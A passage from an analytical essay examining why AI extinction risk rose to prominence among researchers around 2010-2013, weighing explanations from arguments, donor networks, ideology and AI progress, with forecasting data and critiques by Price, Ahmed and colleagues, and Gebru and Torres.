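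This explanation fits the period well, since it accounts for Chalmers's observation that academics had mostly ignored the intelligence explosion and for Karnofsky's later conclusion that AI researchers were often uninterested or afraid of seeming unserious. But Price's other main example, cold fusion, suggests some caution. Scientists had long treated the claim that nuclear reactions can release heat at ordinary temperatures as a classic case of pseudoscience. Google funded a research programme on it, and in 2019 the researchers announced mainly negative results. Price says the field's reputation still improved immediately, and new public grants followed. If money and a famous name can make a subject respectable while the evidence stays weak, the respectability of AI risk is not evidence that the risk is large.

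Price writes that the Cambridge centre's work "may have played some part" in the change, especially early on, and that the various causes would be hard to disentangle.

Price has also argued that, whatever the danger's probability, scientists were wrong to dismiss it. In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and concentrate on harms that AI was already causing. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, replied that the editors could not possibly have the expertise to rule the danger out. Price (2023), in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, argued more generally that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Hospitals follow this principle when they test many healthy people with mild chest pain to miss very few heart attacks.

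Price suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in ten million flights, as a rough upper limit for acceptable risk from AI. He does not explain what the equivalent of a flight would be. The limit could be a one in ten million chance of an AI catastrophe for each new system, each year or each century, which are very different standards.

Price acknowledges that leading researchers disagree about the danger, but he thinks the burden of proof falls mainly on those who would dismiss it, because their mistake would do far more harm. This is a good reply to somebody who wants to end research on the subject, but it can't show that AI is the greatest risk. By the same reasoning, scientists should take engineered diseases, nuclear war and perhaps many more speculative dangers seriously, and the argument doesn't rank them. The editors of *Nature* complained partly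 about how people divide their attention. Price replies that people can study immediate and long-term harms together, which may well be efficient, but somebody still has to decide how much to spend on each.

Price draws another lesson from the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986. NASA's managers had aimed for a risk of catastrophic failure of one in 100,000, but the engineers the physicist Richard Feynman asked put it nearer one in a hundred. The two figures differ by a factor of a thousand, even though NASA had already built and flown the shuttle. The estimates of AI risk in Aird's database range from Fodor's 0.05% to the researcher Buck Shlegeris's 50%, which is also a factor of a thousand.

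### Arguments, donors and ideology

Participants tend to say the shift happened because Chalmers, Bostrom and the Singularity Institute's researchers stated the case clearly enough for outsiders to test it, and because those outsiders found no decisive objection. Karnofsky's change of mind is the best documented example.

Critics focus on who made the case for AI risk and who funded it. Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues, in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (2024), describe overlapping groups that share the ideas of effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited money and time. They argue that these groups sustain one another through online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions, and so produce both the claims about AI and the people who believe them.

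Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres place more weight on ideology in *The TESCREAL bundle* (2024). The acronym stands for a group of related movements that includes effective altruism, transhumanism (the hope of using technology to go beyond human limits) and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the distant future). Gebru and Torres trace the outlook behind the pursuit of AGI to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that talk of safety and benefiting humanity helps the people building such systems evade responsibility for the harm they do now.

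Each account explains part of what happened between 2010 and 2013. Networks explain much about who wrote what. Chalmers returned to the subject after the Singularity Institute invited him to its summit, and Tallinn, one of the Institute's donors, helped found the Cambridge centre. Without these connections, the symposium or the centre might not have come about at that time. But much of what Ahmed and colleagues describe developed later, so their account explains the spread of the idea better than its origin.

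Ideology helps explain why these authors cared much more about extinction than about disasters that leave survivors, but it is less helpful for explaining why AI rose to the top. A longtermist has as much reason to fear a virus that kills everyone as a machine that does, and Bostrom's 2013 paper, with its figure of 10⁵² future lives, put neither first. In 2002, when his hopes for transhuman technology were already plain, he had ranked AI fourth among causes of sudden extinction. Because the ideology hardly changed over those years, it cannot by itself explain why the ranking changed.

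The same objection applies to any account based on argument alone, since Good had published the central idea in 1965. The publications of 2010 to 2013 added important steps, especially about machines' goals, but AI also advanced quickly after 2012. People who had rejected the arguments because the machines seemed too far away then had a reason to reconsider, even without a new argument or a grant.

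### Evidence that could separate the explanations

In 2008 the Oxford respondents thought nanotechnology weapons exactly as likely as AI to cause extinction, and the same circle of people knew the arguments for both. Transhumanists had high hopes for nanotechnology, and its best-known advocate, Eric Drexler, was a visitor at the Future of Humanity Institute when it helped to prepare the 2015 report. Yet that report put nanotechnology's chance of an infinite impact at only 0.01%, and Ord included it in a 2% estimate for miscellaneous human-made risks. A shared ideology would not explain why the estimates for AI and nanotechnology diverged. Progress in AI might explain it, and so might donors such as Tallinn, if nobody with similar money and conviction took up nanotechnology. Comparing the history of grants in both fields with the history of technical progress would help to show which came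 first.

Many superforecasters in the tournament did not belong to the groups that Ahmed and colleagues describe. The superforecasters still ranked AI first for extinction, which suggests that the ranking appeals to some people outside those groups. But after months in which they could hear the arguments, their median estimate was only about an eighth of the AI specialists'. This gap is consistent with self-selection explaining much of the specialists' alarm, but also with the specialists simply knowing more.

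The Forecasting Research Institute later brought sceptics and worried participants together to work out why they disagreed. The median worried participant began with a 25% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI and ended with 20%, while the sceptics ended at 0.12%. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Of six worried participants who lowered theirs, three cited the attention that politicians and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. A few weeks of argument evidently moved the participants very little, but most of them had already made up their minds.

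A record of what people believed before they encountered the arguments, the community or its funding would be more informative. It would favour the participants' account if researchers with no connection to the field had recorded their estimates in 2009, then raised the figure for AI above the others after reading Chalmers and Bostrom, and the critics' account if estimates rose mainly after people took jobs or grants in the field. Karnofsky's history is the closest thing to such a record, and it supports both sides. He rejected the Singularity Institute's case in 2012, when he had nothing to gain by accepting it, and began to fund work on AI only after he had changed his mind. But he changed it largely because of how other people in the field reacted to the arguments.
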